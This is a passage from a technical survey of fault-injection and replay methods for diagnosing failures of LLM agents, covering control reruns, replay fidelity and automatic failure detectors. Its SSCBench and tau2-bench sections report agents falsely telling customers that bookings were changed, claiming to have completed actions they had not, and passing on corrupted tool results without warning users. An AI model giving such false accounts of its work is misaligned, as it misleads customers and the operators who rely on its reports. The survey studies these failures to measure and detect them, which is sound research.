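The control arm should not include the original clean run, because the experimenter chose that run for having succeeded. The control also has to rerun every step that the faulted arm reruns. When the fault is a changed instruction, the faulted step runs again, so the control must rerun that step with its original instruction. For a vulnerability score, which averages over many tasks, one or two control reruns per task may be enough, and the money is usually better spent on more tasks than on more reruns.

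In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) build this control into a test of how well models diagnose failures. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop and, for each run, named one step and a replacement action for it. The score is the success rate of five continuations after the replacement minus that of five continuations after the agent's original action, which they call a paired placebo. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, reached 51.3 points.

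They also discarded unstable runs in advance, keeping the 103 of 143 candidates whose outcome came out the same in at least four of five replays. Small samples are more informative on such runs, but the scores then apply only to tasks on which the agent behaves consistently. Five replays also let some unstable runs through, since a failed run with a 40% chance of recovering by itself would still pass the check about a third of the time.

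### Failing from the middle and failing from the start

Repeated reruns can also show when in a run failure became likely. For a chosen point in a run, *Before the Fall* (2026) compares two probabilities:

Δ = P(failure when the agent continues from that point) − P(failure when the agent starts again)

If the agent fails 80% of the time when rerun from the midpoint but only 20% of the time from the start, something in the first half did harm. If it fails 80% of the time from the midpoint and 75% from the start, the task is too hard for it, and looking for a faulty step has little point. A *Δ-minimal failing prefix* is the shortest opening stretch of a run after which failure is clearly more likely than at the start.

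The experiments used small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on tasks such as calendar management and refunds. Some runs failed naturally, and others contained a soft fault, which altered the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments without directly breaking any records.

| Runs | Failure set in partway | Failure likely from the start | Unstable under replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
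| 50 runs with a soft fault | 7 | 20 | 23 |

All 50 runs in the bottom row contained a planted fault, but replay found only seven runs with a point partway through that clearly raised the risk of failure. A data set that automatically labelled the planted fault as the cause would have little evidence for the other 43 labels. The samples are small, and stronger models would probably produce fewer runs that were likely to fail from the start.

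The difference in the chance of success between the midpoint and the start reflects everything that happened in between. To narrow down where the chance changed, Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs from many points, estimated the chance of success at each, and added reruns where that chance seemed to fall. This took an average of 331 reruns for each of 47 failed runs.

Four language models produced 162 labels, each naming a step as the first mistake. In 107 cases (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at the named step, and only seven labels pointed to the step with the largest drop. With 16 reruns on each side of a step, the standard error of a drop can be as high as 18 percentage points, so the true chance of success may have fallen by about ten points in some of the 107 cases, but a very large drop is unlikely in most of them.

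### What the experimenter has to restore

A fair comparison needs both arms to continue from the state that the recorded run had reached. This state includes:

- the message history, with every message that later steps can read;
- the results that tools returned before the chosen step;
- files and databases, including changes the run had already made;
- the model's own state, meaning the same version and settings and, ideally, the same internal numbers it had computed from the text so far;
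- anything else that affects later steps, such as random-number generators, clocks and the number of steps the agent has left.

Luan and colleagues' replay tool, SymTrace, restores the messages and tool results by restarting the system and answering each model or tool call with the recorded reply. It first checks that each request matches the recorded one, and stops the replay if one differs.

This doesn't restore the state of external systems. If the original run created a customer record, the replay returns the stored confirmation, but the record won't exist unless someone restores the database or safely repeats the write. Live calls after the chosen step can also return different results from the original run. In one replay, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded returned an error.

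Shen and colleagues rebuilt the files as well, by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh software container and checking the output and changed files after each step. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that varied between executions, so the researchers excluded them. Excluding them is safer than continuing from a doubtful state, but the results may provide little evidence about tasks with unpredictable environments.

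A saved state can be copied exactly and still lack information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Checksums confirmed that the copies were identical to the saved states, but the continuations differed from the originals in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the current position of the random-number generator. When they restored that position too, every continuation matched.

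Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and always agreed. The final grade never changed either, because the program repeated each failed call until it worked. The experiment shows how a restoration can go wrong unnoticed, but it does not measure how much this would affect a language-model agent.

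### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Ro and colleagues tried to remove the randomness instead of measuring it by running Sherlock's fault-injection experiments at temperature 0. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token (a word or part of a word) other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output.

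In practice, the output can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a server that processes several requests together, the order can depend on how many requests are in the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

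The 85 failures in Luan and colleagues' 162 repeats occurred at temperature 0. Changes in web pages may explain some of them, but in one of their replay tests, three attempts with identical histories and no further tool calls produced three different answers. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same untrained coding agent three times at temperature 0. It solved 22.6% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between evaluations.

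Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a server they controlled, the replies matched for all 34 calls.

Even if temperature 0 made every run repeatable, it would show only one of the paths the workflow could take when deployed at a higher temperature. Suppose a workflow always answers a question correctly without a fault, and its writer detects a corrupted figure 40% of the time at the normal temperature. The true loss on that question is 0.60. At temperature 0, the writer either always detects the figure or never does, so the measured loss is 0 or 1. Averaging over many questions reduces this error, but the average still describes the workflow's most likely paths and may differ from the average at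 normal settings. Ro and colleagues observed that the failure rate changes with the sampling settings.

It is therefore better to run both arms repeatedly at the settings used in deployment. Giving both arms the same random numbers would remove some of the noise, but as Shah points out, this is hard once their texts diverge.

### Feeding a recorded text back to a model

Many replay methods restore a model's state by sending it the recorded text again. While a model writes, it stores numbers computed from each token. When it receives the whole text at once, it recomputes those numbers in larger blocks, with slightly different rounding. Matteson (2026) measured the effect of these differences in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, using three small models and a set of school maths problems.

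Matteson looked at points where the model had chosen between two almost equally likely tokens. At each point, the model continued several times from the token it had chosen and several times from the alternative. Matteson used the difference in accuracy to estimate the effect of the choice. Using the same random seeds each time, Matteson made every estimate twice from the stored numbers, in exactly the same way, and a third time after feeding the text back into the model.

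The exact repeat shows how much estimates vary when nothing has changed. In the main test, with four continuations per token, 15.1% of the estimates changed between positive, zero and negative on the exact repeat, compared with 33.8% after re-feeding. Across six configurations, 9% to 23% of estimates changed on the exact repeat, and re-feeding raised that share by 14 to 28 percentage points.

Most of the changes were to or from zero, which can easily happen with so few continuations. Only 3.9% of the estimates in the main test switched between positive and negative. The average shift was close to zero, so a score averaged over many steps should be largely unaffected. Choosing individual steps is riskier. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, once with re-feeding and once from the stored numbers. Of the tokens in either selection, 68% were in both, compared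 with 84% for the exact repeat.

When Matteson used batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of what else the server is processing, all 395 estimates were identical in all three passes. A team that runs its own models can use such software, but customers of a hosted model usually can't choose how the provider runs it.

Fault injection requires re-feeding, because the model has no stored numbers for text the experimenter has just changed. The control arm should therefore re-feed the original text in the same way, so that the extra noise affects both arms. The effect of re-feeding may differ in size in ordinary workflows, since Matteson deliberately chose near-ties. Most tokens aren't near-ties, but a long output is likely to contain several.

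### Does targeted repair beat running the task again?

Luan and colleagues tested whether repair methods fix the cause of a failure or just benefit from another attempt. They ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on 200 web tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They then tried six repair methods on every failure.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
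| Rerun from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain full rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun from a suspicious step, with advice | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method checks each step for signs of trouble, such as a broken constraint or repeated actions without progress. It then returns to the step where the trouble appeared and adds an instruction to address it. In one attempt, it repaired nearly three times as many failures as plain reruns did in three, and its advantage was statistically clear in all three systems. Reflection and criticism did no better than a plain rerun, so their successes could easily have been due to chance.

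The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the chosen step from the effect of the advice, because reruns from a random step or the last step received no evidence about what had gone wrong. It lacks a control that reruns from the same suspicious step without advice, which would show how many of those runs recover by themselves. That number is probably small, since even three plain reruns rescued only 6.90% of the failures, so most of the 20.15% looks like a real effect.

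In a separate test, Luan and colleagues found that reusing recorded steps made the same failure more likely to recur. It recurred in 67.97% of attempts when they restarted the task, and in 80.78% when they replayed the record up to the failing step and then let the system continue. The gain was 9.8 percentage points for failures with two or three reusable recorded events, which were most of them, and 25.7 points for those with nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check of 72 judgements confirmed five mistakes.

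Some apparent repairs were also lucky guesses. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. A plain rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, although the agents had never found the weather records and had relied on general historical patterns. An experiment that scores only the final answer would count this as a success in either arm.

### Random noise and systematic error

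More reruns reduce random noise but not an error that always pushes the result in the same direction. Suppose the true effect of a fault is 0.35, as in the example with 20 reruns per arm, but the restoration loses a downloaded report in the faulted arm only. If this makes another 10% of the faulted runs fail, the estimate centres on 0.45.

| Reruns per arm | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
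|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.141 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.070 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| 320 | 0.035 | 0.38 to 0.52 |

With 320 reruns, the interval is narrow and excludes the true value. If the control arm had lost the report too, much of the error would have cancelled out, which is another reason to restore both arms in exactly the same way.

Li and colleagues examined replay noise while training a coding agent. Their method restores the agent at up to four decisions per run, tries a different action at each, and uses the difference in the final result as a training signal. To imitate imperfect replay, they replaced the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs from earlier reruns.

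| Share of replayed steps with a replaced output | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, one alternative per decision | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Tasks solved, average of two alternatives | 36.6% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Average shift in the training signal | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Averaging two alternatives seemed to help slightly at every noise level, but performance still fell as the noise increased. The evidence is thin because each result comes from a single training run, and a difference of 0.4 percentage points is two of the 500 test tasks. The added noise was also roughly symmetrical, so the experiment mostly tested the kind of error that averaging can reduce. Li and colleagues warn that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift, and the arithmetic of the lost report supports this.

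They tried to prevent such errors by running a known correct solution to each training task three times in separate environments and dropping the task if the test results differed. This removed 6.8% of one collection and 9.4% of another, often because a test depended on the order of items in a set or on the time zone. However, three runs catch only the worst cases, because a test that fails one time in ten would pass all three 73% of the time.

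### What a study should report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard that calls for both executed reruns and a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run whose history was not edited. The reference has to be the original continuation or a separate reconstruction of it, because restored copies can all share the same mistake. Researchers should also show that their comparison can detect a bad restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 small edits to saved states, and their comparison caught all of them.

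A researcher needs exact replay with the same random numbers to claim that a particular run would have succeeded without the fault. Claiming that the fault raises the failure rate by, say, 35 percentage points requires only repeated runs with and without the fault, and evidence that restored runs behave like the original ones within a margin chosen in advance. With a hosted model, researchers may be able to make only the claim about rates.

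According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the rerun methods they examined, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, reports such a certificate. Shen and colleagues come close to the proposed standard. They compared every replayed step with the record, reported how many runs they couldn't restore, and tested whether reruns from the first step succeeded as often as the original runs. They also repeated some reruns with the agent's full allowance of steps, since an agent restarted late in a run might fail only because it runs out of steps.

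A useful report of the experiment with 20 reruns per arm would give both failure counts, 6 and 13, and the interval around the difference. It would also state the model version and temperature, how the experimenter restored the files and databases, and how many runs could not be restored.

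## SSCBench and agents that choose what to look at next

A control rerun shows how often a run would fail without the fault, but not what the agent had seen by the time it went wrong. In a dynamic workflow, the agent decides which record to open and when, so what it has seen can differ from one faulted run to the next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a set of fault-injection tests that track this for every run.

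In one test, a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to change the flight on an existing booking. The agent sends the request and the injector blocks the change, but the tool still returns "status: success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only then rereads the booking, which still shows the old flight. In another run, the agent rereads the booking first but still tells the customer that the flight has been changed.

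An ordinary score counts one failure for each run, even though the two agents made different mistakes. The first trusted a success message that nothing had contradicted, and would have needed to reread the booking sooner. The second already had the unchanged booking in its context and would have needed to act on it.

Agents also make this kind of false statement when nobody has tampered with their tools, so a false success message is only one possible cause. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent ended by falsely claiming to have completed an action in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

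### Four events and three conditions

He and colleagues look for four events in each faulted run:

| Event | Symbol | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault delivered | *F* | The tool returns the false success message |
| Contradicting evidence seen | *E* | The unchanged booking enters the agent's context |
| Affected fact first used | *S* | The agent first says or does something that depends on whether the flight changed |
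| Fault first relied on | *U* | The agent first treats the change as made |

An agent can use the fact without relying on the fault, for example by telling the customer "the system reports a change, but I still need to confirm it". An agent *adopts* the fault if it relies on the fault at least once.

The order of *E* and *S* gives three conditions. The agent sees the evidence before it first uses the fact (*E* < *S*), sees it only afterwards (*S* < *E*), or never sees it. The conditions depend on first use rather than first reliance because a run that resists the fault has no first reliance and would drop out of the comparison. The choice made little difference in these tests, as first use and first reliance were the same step in all 101 airline runs that adopted the false success message.

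Evidence counts only if it is enough to show the agent that the faulty message is wrong. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as that message, concern the same booking and the same request, and be unaffected by the injector. A related record may not qualify. For example, a shop's product record lists the sizes on sale, but the agent can't use it to identify a wrong size in an order without knowing which version of the product the order refers to.

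### Faults the agent could have discovered

It would be unfair to blame an agent for missing a fault it couldn't discover, so He and colleagues accepted a test case only if they had a *witness* for it. A witness is a continuation from the point of injection in which the agent sees the contradicting evidence before it uses the fact (*E* < *S* < ∞). In this continuation, the agent may use only its normal tools and permissions, and every detail it enters into a tool must come from the conversation or the tools. In the airline example, reading the booking immediately after the success message is enough.

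They used four faults, which differ in how the agent can get the evidence:

| Fault | What the injector does | What contradicts it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Blocks a booking change but keeps the success message | The unchanged booking | The agent has to reread the booking |
| Wrong option | Changes an option of an ordered item | The product record, once linked to the item | Earlier in the conversation or in a later lookup |
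| Wrong return date | Moves a return flight to an earlier date | The date of the outbound flight | In the same tool response as the fault |
| Wrong payment type | Changes the category of a payment | The payment's identifier | In the same tool response as the fault |

They screened candidates in a fixed order until they had 30 cases of each fault, or 120 in total. The tasks come from the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The five models tested were DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Three of them ran each case up to three times, and the total across all five was 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use only each model's first run on each case.

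Each model faced faults only on tasks it had already solved without them, which included just 18 to 22 of the 30 wrong-option tasks. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the fault, but it excludes tasks the model finds hard, where it might check its work more or less often. The rates cover only four faults in two simulated domains, and they could be very different with other tools.

### One fault, three tests

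In the false-success test, 101 of 141 runs adopted the fault. The models differed greatly in when they saw the evidence:

| Model | Runs | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | Evidence never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
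| All runs | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The overall adoption rate of 72% overstates how often agents ignore evidence that a tool has failed, because only 57 runs tested this. The agent adopted the fault in 17 of them (30%). In the other 84 runs, the agent had a success message and no contradicting evidence when it first used the fact, so it unsurprisingly adopted the fault every time.

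Comparing models by their overall rates is even riskier. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in one of 29. The clear difference between them is that Luna rereads the booking before reporting the result. V4 Pro never saw any conflicting evidence, so we can't conclude from these rates that Luna is better at weighing it.

The agents themselves determined which runs had the evidence in time, so the gap between 30% and 100% does not measure how much the evidence helps. An agent that rereads a booking may also be more careful in other ways. He et al. therefore call these comparisons descriptive rather than causal.

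The condition can also vary between runs of the same model on the same case, as it did in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs. The evidence therefore has to be located separately in every run.

### A cue to reread the booking

In a further experiment, He and colleagues changed the agents' behaviour directly by removing a cue to reread the booking, then compared 115 matched pairs of runs from four of the models.

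| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reread the booking | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived before use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the fault | 76 | 115 |

Without the cue, eighteen agents still reread the booking, but all did so too late. The fault was the same in both versions, so a small change to the text around the agent was enough to raise adoption from 66% to 100%. The cue might also have made the agents more cautious in general, so the missing evidence may not explain the whole increase. In a separate check on two models, the experimenters made the booking record agree with the false message. Adoption rose from 47 to all 56 runs, which suggests that the contradiction had stopped the agent from making the mistake in nine of the original runs.

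A general request to be careful may help less. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, told two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. When a tool had returned a plausible wrong value, the models treated it as a problem in 59.6% of runs with this instruction and 60.6% without it. An instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls worked somewhat better in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). It lowered the share of runs that passed on a false search result from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the share that passed on a false calculation from 40.2% to 30.4%.

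Telling the agent where to look seems to matter. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a detector that adds a notice to a suspicious tool result and lists tools the agent could use to recover. Across four models, the notices raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. The measured gain disappeared when the notices kept the warning but left out the list of tools.

### Evidence the agent sees but does not use

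Agents can also miss evidence they already have. In the wrong-date test, the outbound flight was in the same response as the false return date, so every agent had the evidence in time. All 149 runs still adopted the fault, compared with 89 of 150 in the test with the wrong payment type. An agent that rereads a booking after changing it is probably checking the change, but an agent that receives two dates has no particular reason to compare them.

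Some agents notice the conflict and still repeat the error. Yang and colleagues corrupted the output of a code tool that two Qwen reasoning models used for arithmetic. When a model reported the corrupted number, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models in their code and search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted content included a warning to the user.

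In the false-success test, the agent adopted the fault and saw the evidence afterwards in 27 runs, and in 26 of them it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. In another 17 runs, it had seen the evidence beforehand and adopted the fault anyway, and in 14 of those it still endorsed the claim at the end. A score based on the agent's final position would count most of the 27 runs as recoveries, even though the customer had already received false information. A change of position also doesn't undo any action the agent took in the meantime.

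*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) reports many silent recoveries of this kind. The experiment replaced one important tool output in successful question-answering runs, then let the agents continue with working tools. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still reached the correct answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence had been wrong. A vulnerability score based on final answers would be low for these steps. That is appropriate if only the final answer matters, but not if the agent reports to a customer or changes a database before finishing.

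### What a changing route does to a node's score

A vulnerability score averages faulted runs as if they all repeated the same test. In the false-success experiment, the adoption rate for the booking-change step is really a mixture:

adoption = share with timely evidence × 0.30 + share without it × 1.00

With timely evidence in 40% of runs, this gives an adoption rate of 0.72. If the agents reread the booking in time in 90% of runs and the two rates stayed the same, adoption would fall to 0.37. If they never reread it in time, adoption would be 1.00. The booking tool and the fault would be identical in all three cases, so the score depends heavily on what the agent chooses to do after the step.

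The average is still useful to a team that wants to know how much damage a false success message would do in its current system. It is less useful for choosing a remedy or predicting the effect of a prompt edit. For those, the team also needs the share of runs with timely evidence and the adoption rate within each condition. Some of these rates may be impossible to estimate. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, had timely evidence in only two runs.

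The faulted run may also lack the step the experimenter wants to corrupt. Two of Kraishan's faults could be injected only when the agent called a particular tool, chosen because the reference solution used it. The agent made that call in only 71% of trials for one fault and 74% for the other. Kraishan sensibly left out the remaining trials, but the faulted runs then include only those in which the agent called the tool, while the clean runs are included whether or not it did. A fairer baseline would be the clean runs in which the agent also called the tool.

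The faulted run can also contain steps that the clean run lacks. In an example from *AgentCheck*, an agent creates a file and finishes in three steps. When the injector returns a permission error instead, the agent checks the directory, reads other files and then reports that it lacks permission. The extra checks and reads have no counterparts in the clean run, so they can't be compared node by node.

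AgentCheck keeps the two runs alike for as long as it can. It stores every tool response from the clean run with the tool's name, arguments and call number, then gives the faulted run these responses while its calls match, and live ones once the agent does something new. Call numbers can still be misleading, since the second reading of a booking may be routine in the clean run but a check on a suspicious result in the faulted one. SSCBench instead identifies a booking change by the booking, flights, cabin and payment method, which is more reliable than a step number when the agent adds steps. It counts a repeated request as another attempt at the same change, unless something else has altered the booking in between.

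Kraishan found that faults added an average of 0.53 to 1.85 steps per run, with the largest increase when the injector made a tool reject one of its usual parameters. *AgentDiff* (2026) finds the first step at which two runs differ, then counts how many consecutive steps in the altered run match none of the later steps in the original. The count is higher for a completely new route than for a brief detour. This measure is more detailed than CAIR's edit distance, which compares only the names of the agents that ran, but neither separates harmful changes of route from helpful ones. Rereading the booking would increase the AgentDiff count, even though the agent ought to do it.

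For a dynamic workflow, it may be better to score a kind of situation than a node. A team could collect many recorded moments just after an agent changes a database, inject a false success message at each, and compare the continuations with control reruns from the same moments. The result would apply to "reporting a database change" wherever it occurs, even if the sequence of steps differs between runs.

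### Finding the first wrong step automatically

Sorting runs by condition requires someone to find the first use and the first reliance in each transcript, which people can do consistently. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 of the faulted runs. In the 86 cases where all three found a first reliance, they chose the same step 84 times. A fourth reviewer settled the disagreements.

He and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with the human labels. The F1 score combines the share of adopting runs that a method finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. AgentRx is a published tool for diagnosing agent failures.

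| Method | F1 for adoption | Exact first reliance found | Runs that resisted the fault but were flagged anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with the transcript, tool descriptions and policy | 0.64 | 34% | 15 of 22 |
| The same judge, also told what would contradict the fault | 0.82 | 49% | 16 of 20 |
| AgentRx, adapted to use the same extra information | 0.82 | 51% | 16 of 30 |
| Rules learned from normal database states | 0.77 | 0% | 29 of 32 |

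Even the best method found the exact step only about half the time, and it had been told what would contradict the fault. Nobody knows this in advance for a natural failure. The learned rules never found the exact step but came within one step of it in 51% of cases. They detect the abnormal data, but the agent's mistake usually comes shortly before or after it.

The last column also shows that the methods often flagged runs in which the agent had received the fault but not relied on it, so they were partly detecting the fault instead of the agent's response. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on matching clean runs from its flag rate on faulted ones. In that study, a judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of faulted runs, depending on the fault, even when the fault had left the reply unchanged. It flagged the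 matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

A test of an adoption detector needs both clean runs and faulted runs in which the agent resisted the fault. The learned rules in SSCBench flagged none of the 40 clean runs, but they incorrectly flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which the agent resisted the fault.

The methods also miss adopting runs more often in some conditions than in others. AgentRx found 93% of those with timely evidence and 90% of those with late evidence, but only 9% of those with none, presumably because nothing in the transcript showed that the agent was wrong. If the same rates applied to the 101 adopting runs in the false-success test, AgentRx would find about 45 of them, and about 35% of those would have had timely evidence, compared with 17% of all 101. The share of mistakes in which agents ignored timely evidence would then look about twice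 as large as it is.

Finding the injected step isn't easy either. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model reading transcripts named that step or one next to it in 57.3% of cases. Higher scores can be misleading, because injection may leave traces that a method learns to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in the Who&When Pro benchmark. A simple word-based classifier, given the reasoning from one step at a time, found the injected error in 95% of runs from the first system and all runs from the second. GPT-4.1, given whole transcripts, found it in 58.8% of runs from the second system. The classifier could not have compared the error with earlier steps, so it must have relied on the wording.

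Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built two sets of injected faults in *CatchBench*. In one set, a rule that looked only for a trace of the editing process found every fault. They decided not to use either set as evidence of how well a method works.

Such shortcuts may not carry over to real failures. On a different benchmark, Xu and Gao found that a similar classifier located 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The injected and natural errors came from different kinds of tasks, which may explain much of the classifier's drop. Still, anyone who trains or chooses a method using injected faults should also test it on natural failures.
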